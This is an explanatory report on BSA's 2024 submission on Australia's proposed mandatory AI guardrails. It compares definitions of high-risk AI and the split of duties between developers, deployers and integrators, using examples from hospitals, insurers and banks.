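# BSA's October 2024 submission on Australia's proposed mandatory AI guardrails

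## The 2024 proposals, BSA and its filing

BSA | The Software Alliance is a trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses. On 3 October 2024 it sent the Australian government its comments on a plan to regulate artificial intelligence. The plan, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had published four weeks earlier, proposed ten binding duties, or "guardrails", for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings, where a system could do enough harm to justify special rules. Australia had few rules written for AI at the time, but its laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination, competition and copyright already applied to AI, and it had a set of voluntary AI Ethics Principles for companies.

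The department wanted advice on how to define high-risk AI, how to divide the guardrails between firms that make AI and firms that use it, and what kind of law should impose them. BSA's members build AI tools largely for other companies to use, so the answers would determine how much of the burden fell on them and how much on their customers.

### From discussion paper to proposals

The government had consulted on AI regulation twice before. In March 2022 it asked whether existing law could cope with automated decision-making and AI. In June 2023, with generative AI in wide use, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked again in a discussion paper. The department's resulting proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), reports an overwhelming view among respondents that voluntary compliance with the Ethics Principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings.

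In its interim response, published on 17 January 2024, the government found broad agreement that voluntary commitments from companies could not prevent harm. It also said that it wanted to leave most AI uses alone, such as parcel delivery, weather monitoring and traffic management. Ed Husic, then the minister for industry and science, said that "Australians want stronger guardrails to manage higher-risk AI", as quoted in iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*. The formal commitment was more cautious and did not promise a bill. In the wording quoted in DailyAI's *Australia considering mandatory guardrails for “high-risk” AI* (2024), the government "will consider mandatory safeguards" for high-risk settings, partly because some harms are difficult or impossible to undo.

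The department set up a temporary AI Expert Group to help it work out the options. The group's members had knowledge of law, ethics, technology, and Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander values. The department combined the group's advice with feedback from earlier consultations and from the rest of government, and released the proposals paper on 5 September 2024. Submissions were due by 4 October, and BSA filed one day before the deadline.

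The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received more than 300 submissions, according to its *Published responses*, and most respondents agreed to publication. Government bodies and academics responded as well as industry. Their submissions included the Department of Home Affairs' *Home Affairs submission*, the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, and the *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024) from the Human Technology Institute, a centre at the University of Technology Sydney.

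### Why the department wanted duties before harm

Under much of Australia's existing law, a regulator or an injured person acts after harm has occurred. The department wanted to add *ex ante* duties, which apply before harm occurs. It would place them on whoever in the supply chain could best prevent harm before anyone used the AI system or became subject to its decisions. The department observed that Australia already regulates gene and nuclear technology at the point of development but had few comparable rules for AI.

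The comparison is limited because few organisations handle nuclear material, whereas almost any business can buy software with AI in it. A licensing regime suited to nuclear material would be absurd for AI software. The department accepted this when it confined the guardrails to high-risk settings. But the definition of high risk then matters a great deal, because an organisation that fell within it would owe all the preventive duties whether or not its system had ever hurt anyone.

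The department also argued on economic grounds that low public trust in AI was slowing its adoption, and that regulation would therefore help businesses take it up. It put the possible gain from generative AI at A$45 billion to A$115 billion, citing a 2023 report by Microsoft, a BSA member, and the Tech Council of Australia. Its introduction gave no figure for the link between trust and adoption. BSA (2025), a later submission to the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, argued nearly the reverse, that "overly prescriptive or premature regulation" could discourage businesses from adopting AI. Both sides wanted more adoption but disagreed about whether binding rules would bring it about, and neither document contains evidence that would settle the question.

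The department also considered AI legislation in other countries. The European Parliament had approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024, Canada had a bill before its parliament, and the new British government had announced one. The department reasoned that compatible rules would spare Australian exporters some duplicate compliance and help to avoid a race to the bottom among regulators.

The proposals paper put three sets of questions to respondents:

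- **What counts as high-risk AI?** The department proposed general principles for judging the intended and foreseeable uses of a system, and asked how to treat general-purpose models, which have no single intended use.
- **What must organisations do?** It proposed ten guardrails on testing, transparency and accountability, and asked how they should apply to the different firms along the supply chain.
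- **What kind of law should require it?** It offered a choice between amending existing laws sector by sector, passing a framework law that amended existing laws would then apply, and enacting a single AI Act for the whole economy.

### Models, systems, developers and deployers

An AI *model* is a trained mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as a prediction or a paragraph of text. An AI *system* is the working product built around one or more models, including its interface, data connections and settings. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that has used GPT-4 as a model. A *general-purpose AI model* can be used or adapted for many purposes, as most of the large language models behind today's chatbots can.

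The department sorted organisations into two roles. A *developer* designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. A *deployer* supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service. Both definitions are wide. Companies that adapt or combine AI models or applications count as developers even if they never trained a model themselves, and the deployer definition covers both sellers and buyers of a system. The government's Voluntary AI Safety Standard, a companion document that asked businesses to start similar practices immediately, defined developers somewhat more narrowly. Baker McKenzie's *Australia* reports that it described a developer as an organisation that "designs, develops, tests and provides" AI technologies. Under the standard, deployment could be purely internal to an organisation.

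Suppose a bank screens job applicants with recruitment software built on a language model that the software company rents from an AI laboratory. The laboratory is a developer and the bank is a deployer. The software company seems to be both, since it has combined the laboratory's model with its own application and supplies the resulting system. A large share of BSA's members are in the software company's position.

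### BSA and its members

BSA describes itself as the leading advocate for the global software industry. It lobbies governments in many countries and has testified before the United States Congress and the European Parliament. Its filings to Australian bodies come from a regional office in Singapore. By September 2025 it was calling itself the Business Software Alliance.

In May 2024, BSA (2024) listed 48 members when it wrote to a parliamentary committee on the adoption of AI. Its September 2025 submission listed 42. Thirty-nine companies appear on both lists, so they were very probably members in October 2024 as well. They include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Oracle, SAP, Salesforce, Adobe, Cisco, Workday, ServiceNow, Zoom and the Australian-founded Atlassian, as well as OpenAI and Cohere, which are best known for their AI models. Google, Meta and Anthropic are on neither list.

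BSA's members mostly sell software that other organisations use to run their operations. A month before the Australian filing, BSA (2024) told the US AI Safety Institute, a government body then drafting guidance on the misuse of advanced models, that its members provided cloud storage and data processing, customer relationship management, and human resources software. The May list of products also includes security and collaboration tools. Members put AI into many of these products, and some also sell tools for customers to build their own AI.

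For such companies, the definition of high-risk AI determines which products the guardrails cover. A vendor may sell the same customer a program that ranks job applicants, which is an obvious candidate for the high-risk category, and one that transcribes meetings, which is not. The two brochures that BSA attached to its May 2024 submission focus on harmless uses, such as suppressing noise on video calls, reminding people about missing attachments and forecasting how much stock a shop will need. Neither has an example from hiring or lending. They show that plenty of business AI is low-risk, which the department had already conceded, but they don't help decide where high-risk AI begins.

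BSA has long argued that the law should give developers and deployers duties that match their roles, because a vendor knows how it built and tested a product but may not know how a customer uses it, while the customer is in the opposite position. The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for BSA's members, since a developer need not perform any duty assigned to the deployer. Even so, members have a reason not to shift every duty to their customers, because a product that brings heavy legal duties is harder to sell. Information Age's *Govt's AI regulation proposal is flawed and incomplete*, an opinion piece published by the Australian Computer Society, pointed out that many customers could be affected, since any business running enterprise software developed or updated in the previous two years could be a deployer and would then have to assess its own level of risk.

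BSA's members also do not all want the same thing. OpenAI and Cohere make general-purpose models, so any duty attached to such models would affect them first. A company that builds its products on other companies' models would worry more about whether integrating one makes it a developer.

Many BSA members sell the same product to banks, hospitals and government agencies in dozens of countries. Separate rules for each sector could subject that product to several definitions of high risk. A single Act would set one definition, but if that definition were broad, it would apply broadly in every sector. BSA's general policy in May 2024 was that governments should agree on common AI terms and make their rules interoperable, which is close to what the department said it wanted. This leaves open which of the three legal routes would suit BSA's members best.

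### The filing and BSA's other statements

The public page for the submission, BSA's *Australia* (2024), gives the date, the title "BSA Comments on Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings", and a sentence welcoming the chance to comment to the department. The argument is in an attached PDF that would not open, so this account omits the submission's length, structure, recommendations and answers to particular consultation questions. It instead uses views that BSA expressed to other audiences before and after October 2024, with the date of each.

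There is a fair amount to go on. The October filing was at least the fourth that BSA had made to Australian bodies on AI regulation. In April 2022 BSA (2022) answered the first consultation, which a taskforce in the prime minister's department ran. In July 2023 it answered the discussion paper. Its submission of May 2024, to the parliamentary committee, is a two-page letter with earlier BSA documents attached, and the letter gives the key recommendations of the July 2023 filing:

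- define AI developers and AI deployers separately, and fit the obligations of each to its role;
- concentrate regulation on high-risk uses of AI;
- include impact assessments for those high-risk uses.

BSA uses "impact assessment" to mean a process in which an organisation identifies the risks of a system, estimates how much harm the system could do and documents the steps taken to reduce those risks. The first two recommendations correspond to questions the department asked a year later. The summary does not address the choice between sector laws and a single Act.

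One of the attached papers sets out BSA's AI policy for governments worldwide under twelve headings, from privacy and copyright to workforce training. It supports requiring organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI to carry out impact assessments and to affirm publicly that they have done so. This put BSA on record in Australia, five months before the October filing, in favour of at least one legal duty for high-risk AI, so its objection cannot have been to binding rules as such.

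BSA also tends to make the same case everywhere. The copyright paper in the May 2024 bundle is addressed to "Congress", although the recipients were Australian. On 16 September 2024, less than three weeks before the Australian filing, BSA gave a presentation to a task force in Colorado, which had recently passed its own AI law. In its slides, *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024), BSA praised that law for focusing on high-risk uses and for distinguishing developers from deployers, the same two points it had pressed on the Australian government in 2023. It raised both again in its September 2025 submission to the Productivity Commission. If BSA held a view in Australia in 2023, in Colorado in September 2024 and in Australia again in 2025, it is safe to assume that it held the same view in October 2024, whatever words it used.

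On other points, the 2025 submission is a less certain guide to what BSA asked for in October 2024. By 2025 the Productivity Commission had recommended that the government pause work on mandatory guardrails until it had checked existing laws for gaps, and BSA agreed. BSA also asked for a central body to coordinate AI policy and a copyright exception for AI training. It was responding to a report that did not exist when it wrote to the department, so its support for a pause in particular is evidence only of its position in September 2025.

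## Deciding which AI uses count as high-risk

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed six principles for deciding whether a use of AI is high-risk, and a separate category for general-purpose AI models. BSA argues for a narrower test that treats AI as high-risk if it decides who gets a job, a home, a loan or another important service.

### The six principles

An organisation classifying its AI system would have to consider:

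- (a) the risk of unjustified harm to a person's rights under Australian human rights law, along with Australia's international human rights obligations;
- (b) the risk to a person's safety, or to their bodily or mental health;
- (c) the risk that a person will be defamed, or will suffer legal or comparably serious consequences;
- (d) the risk to groups of people or to the collective rights of cultural groups;
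- (e) the risk to Australia as a whole, including its economy, society and environment, and to the rule of law;
- (f) how severe and how widespread the harms in (a) to (e) would be.

Australia has no federal charter of rights, so principle (a) relies on discrimination law and treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The principle allows proportionate interference with a right, for example to protect public health. Principle (c) follows the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions that have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on someone.

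Principle (f) largely determines which uses count as high-risk, because almost any software carries some small risk under one of the other principles. An organisation would consider who might be harmed, how many people, how severely and how likely the harm is. It would also consider how well its own safeguards reduce the risk. This is a problem because a company with good safeguards could conclude that its system was not high-risk, and so avoid the legal duty to maintain them.

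The department said that organisations should consider the principles "as a whole", but did not say whether a serious risk under one of them was enough. If a system must pose a serious risk under every principle, a machine that could injure people but had no effect on their legal rights might not count as high-risk. If one principle is enough, principle (e) alone could bring in a great many systems. The second reading is surely more sensible, but a statute would have to make it explicit.

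The department applied the principles to some workplace software. A CV scanner that determines whether someone is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it could shut people out of work and discriminate against certain groups. A rostering system could be high-risk, for example if it ignored an employee's caring duties. A program that fills in payroll data from attendance records probably would not be high-risk. These answers seem right, but "could be" does little to help a company that sells rostering software work out whether its product is high-risk.

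### Principles or a list

The EU AI Act and Canada's draft Artificial Intelligence and Data Act both have lists of high-risk uses that include biometrics, employment, access to services, law enforcement and the courts. Only the EU list covers critical infrastructure, education and migration, and only the Canadian list covers the moderation and ranking of online content.

The entries also differ in breadth. The EU list includes specific healthcare uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services. The Canadian draft covers any AI used "in matters relating to health care or emergency services", except certain uses that fall under Canada's medical-device definition.

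The department leaned towards principles for two reasons. A list may sweep in low-risk uses, since even a sensitive field contains plenty of harmless software, and principles can also accommodate sudden advances in the technology. The worry about harmless software is the weaker reason, because the EU Act already has a remedy. A system on the EU list can escape the high-risk category if it only:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
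- improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing human assessment;
- prepares material for an assessment.

The department said Australia might adopt something similar. Its argument about new technology is better, since legislators cannot list a use nobody has thought of. It still asked respondents whether they wanted a list, and suggested that one could go into a new Act or official guidance.

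### General-purpose models

For general-purpose AI models, the department looked at capability instead of use. It feared that a particular harm from a powerful model might become foreseeable only when it was too late to prevent. It therefore proposed applying guardrails to all general-purpose models, but asked whether a smaller or different set of guardrails would suit them better.

This was close to Canada's draft, which imposed duties on every such model. The EU sets minimum duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those that pose "systemic risk", meaning the risk of very large-scale harm. A US executive order then in force required reports from developers whose models exceeded certain thresholds.

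The department also asked how to identify a high-risk model. It suggested advice from a scientific panel, or a computing threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPS. Its glossary defines FLOPS as floating point operations per second, a measure of computer speed, but numbers this large make sense only as the total calculations used to train a model. A developer can work out that total fairly easily, but it is a rough guide to danger because it does not show what the model can do or who will use it. There would be little need for a threshold if guardrails applied to every general-purpose model, so the department was evidently still undecided.

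The University of Sydney asked whether the department meant to cover only general-purpose AI models or also every system that used one. The university runs several chatbots and agents on such models and did not think them risky enough to need legislation. The Reserve Bank of Australia made no specific recommendations but asked for clarity. It quoted a passage in which the department described these models as "AI systems that could be used for a wide range of purposes", although the department had carefully distinguished models from systems elsewhere. Which word the law uses matters a great deal to a company that adds a rented model to its own product.

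### BSA's test of consequential decisions

BSA's public page for the October 2024 submission does not give its position on principles, lists or general-purpose models. In a May 2024 submission to an Australian parliamentary committee, BSA said that an AI system may be high-risk if it makes "consequential decisions", meaning decisions that settle both whether someone qualifies for something and whether they get it, in one of seven areas: jobs, housing, education, credit, insurance, healthcare and entry to physical premises open to the public.

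In September 2025, BSA gave the Productivity Commission the same seven areas but with tighter wording. It required that the system be "specifically developed" to make consequential decisions, and that a decision have "a material legal or similarly significant effect" on a consumer's eligibility. In 2026, when the privacy regulator consulted on transparency about automated decisions, BSA again urged a clear focus on consequential decisions. It very probably held that view in October 2024 too.

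The test combines a short closed list of areas, like the EU's, with a general criterion about the effect on a person, which closely resembles principle (c). Most of its narrowness comes from requiring that a system be "specifically developed" for a purpose and that it make the decision itself. If a system ranks job applicants and a recruiter then chooses among them, the vendor can argue that the system did not make the decision. If an employer uses an ordinary chatbot to reject applicants, the chatbot was not "specifically developed" for that purpose.

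### A hospital and an insurer

BSA's preferred argument for its test is that risk depends on what a system does, not on the sector that uses it. Its 2025 submission gives organising digital files as an example of a low-risk use, and warns against treating a tool as high-risk merely because someone uses it in healthcare. By this reasoning, a hospital's tool for sorting scanned letters into folders would be low-risk, while a health insurer's system that assesses applicants and decides who is eligible for cover could be high-risk.

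| Test | Hospital's file-sorting tool | Insurer's eligibility system |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's draft list | Probably high-risk, because the healthcare entry is so broad | High-risk, as a decision on whether to provide a service |
| EU list | Not high-risk | High-risk, because the list includes risk assessment for health insurance |
| The six principles | Low-risk, unless misfiling could endanger patients | High-risk under (a) and (c), and perhaps (d) |
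| BSA's test | Not high-risk | High-risk, if the vendor built the system to make the decision |

BSA is right that the Canadian healthcare entry could cover the filing tool while leaving a diagnostic device to other laws. But the EU's list, which names uses within each field, classifies both the same way as BSA's test, and the principles usually do too. The example is a good argument against regulating whole sectors, but not a reason to prefer BSA's definition to the department's, which did not classify by sector either.

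Principle (b) and BSA's test would give different results if the hospital's tool also read referral letters and put the urgent ones at the top of the pile. If it misreads a letter, a patient with cancer may wait months for an appointment. Principle (b) clearly applies, and the hospital would have to consider how likely and how serious such errors were. Under BSA's test, the tool probably still wouldn't be high-risk, because the patient remains eligible for treatment and nobody has denied it.

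### Certainty and its price

The best case for BSA's approach is that a vendor can apply it before selling anything. A company knows whether it built a product to decide who gets credit, but it cannot easily estimate the product's effects on Australian society or the rule of law, especially if it has thousands of customers. Developers of high-risk AI would have to complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the guardrails, before deployment. A cautious vendor that was unsure whether a harmless tool counted as high-risk might pay for an assessment anyway, or decide not to offer the tool in Australia.

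But BSA's test achieves this certainty partly by leaving out serious harms. The department described an AI-driven pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen, that gave falsely high readings for patients with darker skin, so doctors undertreated them. The test would not cover this device because it made no decision about eligibility, even though it caused physical harm along racial lines.

BSA's answer to this example is that Australia already requires safety checks on medical devices before sale. BSA also has separate policies for some of the other gaps. In May 2024 it said that rules for critical infrastructure should focus on AI that could override human control and endanger people. It also said that rules for foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models) should be "commensurate with the models' risks and capabilities", and that their developers should share information about limitations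 and testing. So BSA sees reason to regulate more than consequential decisions. But if Parliament used the test to define high-risk AI, these other cases would need their own rules.

A larger omission is the use of AI to exercise government power. BSA's seven areas do not include welfare payments, policing, migration or the courts, all of which are on the EU list. This matters particularly in Australia because of Robodebt, an automated government scheme that unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients and led to a royal commission. Robodebt did not need sophisticated AI, but a modern AI system that did the same job would make the kind of decisions people fear, and it would not clearly fall under "credit" or any of BSA's other six areas.

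Harms to society are harder to classify under either BSA's test or the government's proposed principles. Before a US primary election in 2024, voters received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden encouraged them not to vote. BSA's test would not cover these calls because they did not affect anyone's eligibility for anything. Principle (e) would at least require the maker of a voice-cloning tool to consider such a use, but it would not specify how much risk to democracy is too much. BSA's complaint about vague standards has real force here.

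Few of the other respondents wanted to give up either clarity or flexibility. AIIA's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), from an association of technology companies, asked for clear rules within a framework flexible enough for innovation. Per Capita's *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), from a think tank, asked for a list of specific high-risk activities, though its concern was the power of large technology companies rather than their compliance costs. Support for a list therefore isn't limited to business. A precise list also helps a regulator or an injured person show that a company had duties.

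Swinburne University of Technology (2024) preferred to define high-risk AI by principles, but thought the department's six were closer to a set of issues and potential harms. It suggested aligning them with Australia's existing AI Ethics Principles and adding a list of examples that the government could update, to illustrate the definition but not determine it. The University of Sydney also wanted an evolving list of examples, along with standard tools for rating severity, extent and likelihood. Science and Technology Australia (2024), which represents scientists and technologists, wanted both the principles and a specific list of high-risk uses in an Act.

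Science and Technology Australia's proposal seems the most workable, provided that the listed uses are high-risk by default and the principles can bring in others. A company selling recruitment software would then know whether its product counted as high-risk. A company with an unusual new product would have to assess it against the principles, which is reasonable because such a company is the most likely to cause a harm that legislators had not foreseen. BSA's seven areas would be a decent start on the list, but it should not be limited to them.

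### The same argument in Europe

The EU's experience since then suggests that a list of high-risk uses can still leave uncertainty. The AI Act already listed these uses when it entered into force in August 2024, but in mid-2026 the European Commission was still consulting on guidelines to explain the list. By then, the EU had postponed the duties for listed uses to December 2027.

BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), filed in July, welcomed the Commission's statement that the list was exhaustive, calling it a "predictable baseline". It also commented on many individual paragraphs, up to number 255. BSA wanted objective thresholds for when a tool has "material influence" on a decision, so that the list would exclude standard tools for summarising documents. It also wanted to exclude ordinary cybersecurity products and tools that draft and distribute job advertisements.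 Some of these requests are sensible clarifications. They also show that a company can know "recruitment" is on a list without knowing whether the list covers its product.

BSA asked the Commission to treat a system that classifies whether job applicants have the required experience as performing a narrow procedural task, provided that a human recruiter sets the criteria and reviews the results. This would take the system out of the high-risk category. Such a system is similar to the CV scanner that the Australian department gave as its clearest example of high-risk AI. The difference is the recruiter's review, but a recruiter with 2,000 applications may not look closely at those the software has marked as unqualified. BSA's preference for tests based on decisions therefore has large practical effects even where BSA accepts the list of high-risk uses.

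The sharpest disagreement was over general-purpose AI. BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) says the European Commission's draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk wherever high-risk uses were "feasible and reasonably foreseeable", unless its provider consistently prevented them. BSA objected in September that no provider can block every such use, so almost any general-purpose system would count as high-risk. It wanted the Commission to delete the sentence containing this test and classify systems by their intended purpose. In July it had also asked the Commission to take account of contract terms and usage policies that rule out high-risk uses.

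BSA is right that a capable chatbot can foreseeably be used for nearly anything, including screening job applicants. But under a test of intended purpose, the provider chooses the purpose and can easily add a contract term excluding high-risk uses. A fairer rule might count such terms only when the provider also takes reasonable steps to enforce them. Australia would have faced the same problem, because the department's principles applied to "intended and foreseeable uses" from the start.

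## Dividing duties between developers and deployers

The ten guardrails in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' 2024 proposals paper apply to both developers and deployers, but most of them require different things of each. The department set out a provisional split of these duties in an attachment and asked for comments on it.

| Guardrail | Developer's part | Deployer's part |
|---|---|---|
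| 1. Publish an accountability process | Set out policies, responsibilities, staff training and a plan for complying with the law | Say who oversees and monitors the system in use |
| 2. Manage risks | Identify risks and find ways to reduce them | Follow the developer's instructions, manage the risks of its own use and watch for unforeseen ones |
| 3. Protect systems and govern data | Check, trace and secure the training and test data | Check and safeguard any data it adds |
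| 4. Test and monitor | Test performance, then refine the system after release | Monitor the system for new risks |
| 5. Allow human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand it and intervene | Train the people who oversee it |
| 6. Inform people about AI | Make it possible to label AI-generated content | Label such content, and tell people when AI makes decisions about them or they are dealing with AI |
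| 7. Let people challenge outcomes | None | Set up a way to complain |
| 8. Share information along the supply chain | Explain the system's capabilities, limits and risks | Report incidents and new risks to the developer |
| 9. Keep records | Document data, design, training and testing | Document deployment and use |
| 10. Assess conformity | Check compliance with the guardrails before deployment | Possibly repeat the check after retraining or changing the system |

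Developers would do most of the technical work. Developers of general-purpose models would also have to do adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to bring out dangerous behaviour. Any organisation training a very large model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have to tell the government about it.

The department wanted each duty to go to whoever was "best equipped" to address the risk at that stage. This depends on who has important information, such as the training data, and who can change the system. If a company uses a model through an API, a connection over which its software sends requests to someone else's computers, the developer still runs and controls the model. A company that downloads an open-source model can alter it. The same guardrail could reasonably require more of the company that downloads the model than of the one that uses an API, but the attachment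 has only one column for deployers.

### What each company knows and controls

BSA's 2023 explainer, *AI Developers and Deployers*, defines developers as companies that design, code or produce AI systems, and deployers as companies that use them. A company can be both, as when a cybersecurity firm writes AI software to monitor network traffic and runs it on its own platforms. BSA bases its case for giving each role different duties on control as well as knowledge. A deployer generally can't change another company's design decisions, and a developer generally can't dictate how customers use its product.

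The explainer's main precedent is privacy law. Many countries distinguish a controller, which decides how and why to process personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. The comparison is only partly apt because an AI vendor, unlike a processor, makes most of the design choices itself and may sell the same product to thousands of customers. The deployer is often the one following instructions, and guardrail 2 would require it to do so.

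BSA would have both developers and deployers document their work on high-risk AI. A developer would record the system's intended purpose, known limitations and high risks, an overview of the training data, and a summary of how it evaluated the system before sale. A deployer would record its own purpose, the risks, any notices to the people affected and, "if applicable", its evaluation and monitoring of the system.

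These lists overlap with several of the guardrails but are less demanding. Under the lists, a developer would have to summarise its evaluation, while guardrail 4 would require it to test the model against specific, measurable standards of performance. The lists also have no equivalent of the complaints process in guardrail 7. In May 2024 BSA called robust testing of high-risk AI "critical", but it wanted the technical standards for testing to come from voluntary, market-driven work.

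The difference is greatest for guardrail 10, which would require a conformity assessment ending in a certificate of compliance. The department had not decided whether developers could assess themselves or would need a third party or a regulator to do it. Self-assessment would be fairly close to the impact assessments BSA already supported. Using an outside assessor would be a much bigger step, though apparently a popular one. *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), a submission from the consumer organisation CHOICE, reports a survey of 1,058 households in which 69% wanted an independent third party to assess the risks of AI products before release. The question covered AI products in general, not only high-risk ones.

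Confidentiality could also be a problem. BSA said in May 2024 that countries should not require "algorithmic disclosure" as a condition for doing business. Guardrail 8 would take account of trade secrets when developers share information with deployers. Guardrail 9 would let authorities see design specifications and test results, though its list of records does not mention source code. BSA would presumably decide whether to object based on how detailed the specifications had to be.

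### The integrator

The department's definitions matter most to a company that builds products on someone else's model, because they make it both a developer and a deployer. The department knew this boundary was difficult and asked how far a deployer should be able to adapt a model without becoming a developer. It noted that in the EU a company takes on the developer's role if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under its own name.

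In its September 2025 submission to the Productivity Commission, BSA proposed a third role for such companies, that of integrator. An integrator connects its customers to another firm's general-purpose model through its own software, or otherwise builds the model into a product for others, without substantially modifying the model. BSA considers an integrator well placed to tell the next company in the supply chain how it has changed the model, leaving out any sensitive details.

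The department's 2024 proposals do not include an integrator role, although they briefly suggest that infrastructure providers might have to share data or warn of risks. BSA's 2023 explainer covers only developers and deployers, and its May 2024 paper adds only an undefined reference to "other parties within the value chain". The integrator role is therefore evidence of BSA's position in 2025, but not necessarily of what it asked for in October 2024.

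The 2025 submission also defines developers more narrowly than the department did. To be a developer of high-risk AI, a company must do one of the following:

- design a system specifically intended for high-risk use;
- substantially modify a system that is already high-risk;
- substantially modify another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A company that merely combined a rented model with its own application might do none of these.

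Recognising integrators is sensible because a company that adds a chatbot to its accounting software has little in common with the laboratory that trained the model. But the duty BSA suggests for integrators is very light. An integrator that leaves the model unchanged seems to have nothing to report, even though it may have written the model's standing instructions and chosen which documents the model can search. Those choices can affect the answers as much as retraining would, so the customer needs to know about them too.

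### A bank buys a loan-assessment system

BSA illustrates its argument with a bank that buys an AI system to sort loan applications. The developer knows about the training data and how the features work. The bank deals with the applicants, decides who gets a loan and is in the best position to judge whether its lending is fair.

That example has two companies, but today there would often be three. Suppose an AI laboratory makes a general-purpose model, a software vendor uses it to build a loan-assessment system, and a bank buys the system. Under the department's definitions, the laboratory is a developer, the bank is a deployer, and the vendor is both. Under BSA's 2025 definitions, the vendor is a developer of high-risk AI because it designed the system specifically to assess loans. The laboratory is not one, because it did not design its model for lending. The vendor also fits BSA's description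 of an integrator, but BSA places integrators "outside of" the high-risk roles, so the developer's duties presumably take priority.

The laboratory, the vendor and the bank can each do only part of the testing. The laboratory can examine the training data and the model's internal workings but doesn't know how the bank lends. The vendor can test the finished system, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. But if it rents the model through an API, it probably can't inspect the training data, so BSA's assumption about what developers know doesn't hold for this vendor. Only the bank can compare the system's assessments with what borrowers later repaid, but it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

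The department wanted the laboratory and the vendor to do the testing and the bank to do the monitoring. It also wanted makers of general-purpose models to address the risks of all foreseeable uses by their clients, so the laboratory would have to consider the risks of using its model for lending. BSA wanted the vendor to document its evaluation and the bank to document any evaluation of its own. The laboratory would share information about the model's capabilities, limitations, testing and security, in proportion to the risk. That information is useful to the vendor, but sharing it is a much smaller task than addressing the risks of every foreseeable use.

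Both schemes leave the bank to tell the applicant about the AI, which makes sense because only the bank deals with applicants. Guardrail 6 covers AI that makes or informs a decision, so the bank would have to disclose the system even if a loan officer had the final say. ANZ's *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), a submission from one of Australia's largest banks, argued that the duty should go no further than the rules on automated decisions in a privacy bill then before Parliament.

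If the bank rejects the application, guardrail 7 would make the bank alone responsible for handling a challenge. The bank would have to put someone in charge of human intervention and give the applicant enough information to make the challenge meaningful. But the vendor's design or the laboratory's model may have caused the rejection. Guardrail 8 would require developers to help the bank interpret the system's outputs, though this may not be enough to explain a particular rejection. ANZ was unsure how human control could work where the AI's reasoning is not visible. It also wanted banks to use their existing complaints procedures, and said that customers could not feasibly challenge some uses, such as fraud detection.

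In its explainer, BSA accepts that the deployer is the one that knows about complaints, but does not call for a duty to resolve them. Its May 2024 paper instead supports a right to opt out of consequential decisions that AI makes without any human interaction. This right would not help an applicant who learned about the system only after being rejected, or one whose application a loan officer had glanced at. The department's proposal is better here and seems closer to what people want. In CHOICE's survey, 80% agreed that customers unhappy with an AI decision should be able to speak to a person.

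Each company would keep its own records under either scheme. The laboratory would document the model, the vendor its design and tests, and the bank its use of the system. A regulator investigating discrimination would need all three sets and would have to confirm that they described the same version of the system. Guardrail 9 would at least require companies to hand over their records on request, whereas BSA lists what to document but does not specify who may see the records.

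The laboratory is also likely to be overseas, because foreign companies develop most highly capable general-purpose models. ANZ pointed out that it was unclear whether the guardrails applied to developers outside Australia. If they did not, the vendor and the bank would depend on information from a company with no legal duty to provide it.

### Gaps between companies

Dividing duties by role avoids requiring companies to do things they cannot do. If the law required the bank to verify the laboratory's training data, the bank could do little more than obtain a written assurance. Customers also want a clear division, so BSA's argument is not just special pleading for vendors. ANZ wanted the guardrails themselves to specify the duties of each role, and complained that the Voluntary AI Safety Standard did not distinguish them clearly. FinTech Australia's *Mandatory Guardrails For AI In High-Risk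 Settings Proposals Paper Submission* also called for clear definitions of roles in the supply chain.

But a company partly chooses what it knows and controls. If a vendor's duties depend on what it already knows, it has a reason not to ask customers how its product performs. Cloud software also weakens BSA's claim that developers lose control after a sale, because a developer that supplies its model through an API can change the model, restrict its use or withdraw it at any time.

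Harm can also come from how several companies' work combines. The laboratory's model might be slightly less accurate for applicants with irregular incomes, the vendor's instructions might make this worse, and the bank might set a strict threshold for approval. Each company could complete its own assessment honestly without anyone noticing that the combined system was rejecting good borrowers.

CHOICE wanted guardrails along the entire supply chain and feared that unclear governance would let companies avoid responsibility. It cited the partnership between the radiology company I-MED and the AI developer harrison.ai. The news site Crikey had reported on a leaked harrison.ai email that shifted blame to I-MED over patients' consent. CHOICE asked for stronger duties for company governance and said that AI's autonomy should not be a defence when harm occurs. It broadly supported the department's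 ten guardrails, and its position is compatible with separate duties for developers and deployers, as long as a company cannot escape responsibility simply by pointing to another company's role.

One remedy would be to make the vendor responsible for the complete loan system, including the model it chose. The vendor may be unable to inspect the training data, but it can refuse to use a model whose maker will not share test results. BSA might object that the vendor does not control the model, but a carmaker has to fix faulty brakes even if it bought them from a supplier, and buyers would be worse off if it did not.

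Companies would also need to tell each other when something goes wrong. Mitchell (2024), in *BSA Raises Concerns Over AI Incident Reporting Language in Draft Guidance*, quotes BSA telling a US standards agency that AI's complexity and ubiquity affect "who will know about incidents". This is a fair warning about badly designed reporting rules, but it also supports guardrail 8. Twenty lenders might each see a few strange rejections and put them down to chance, but the vendor could recognise a pattern if all of them reported the rejections.

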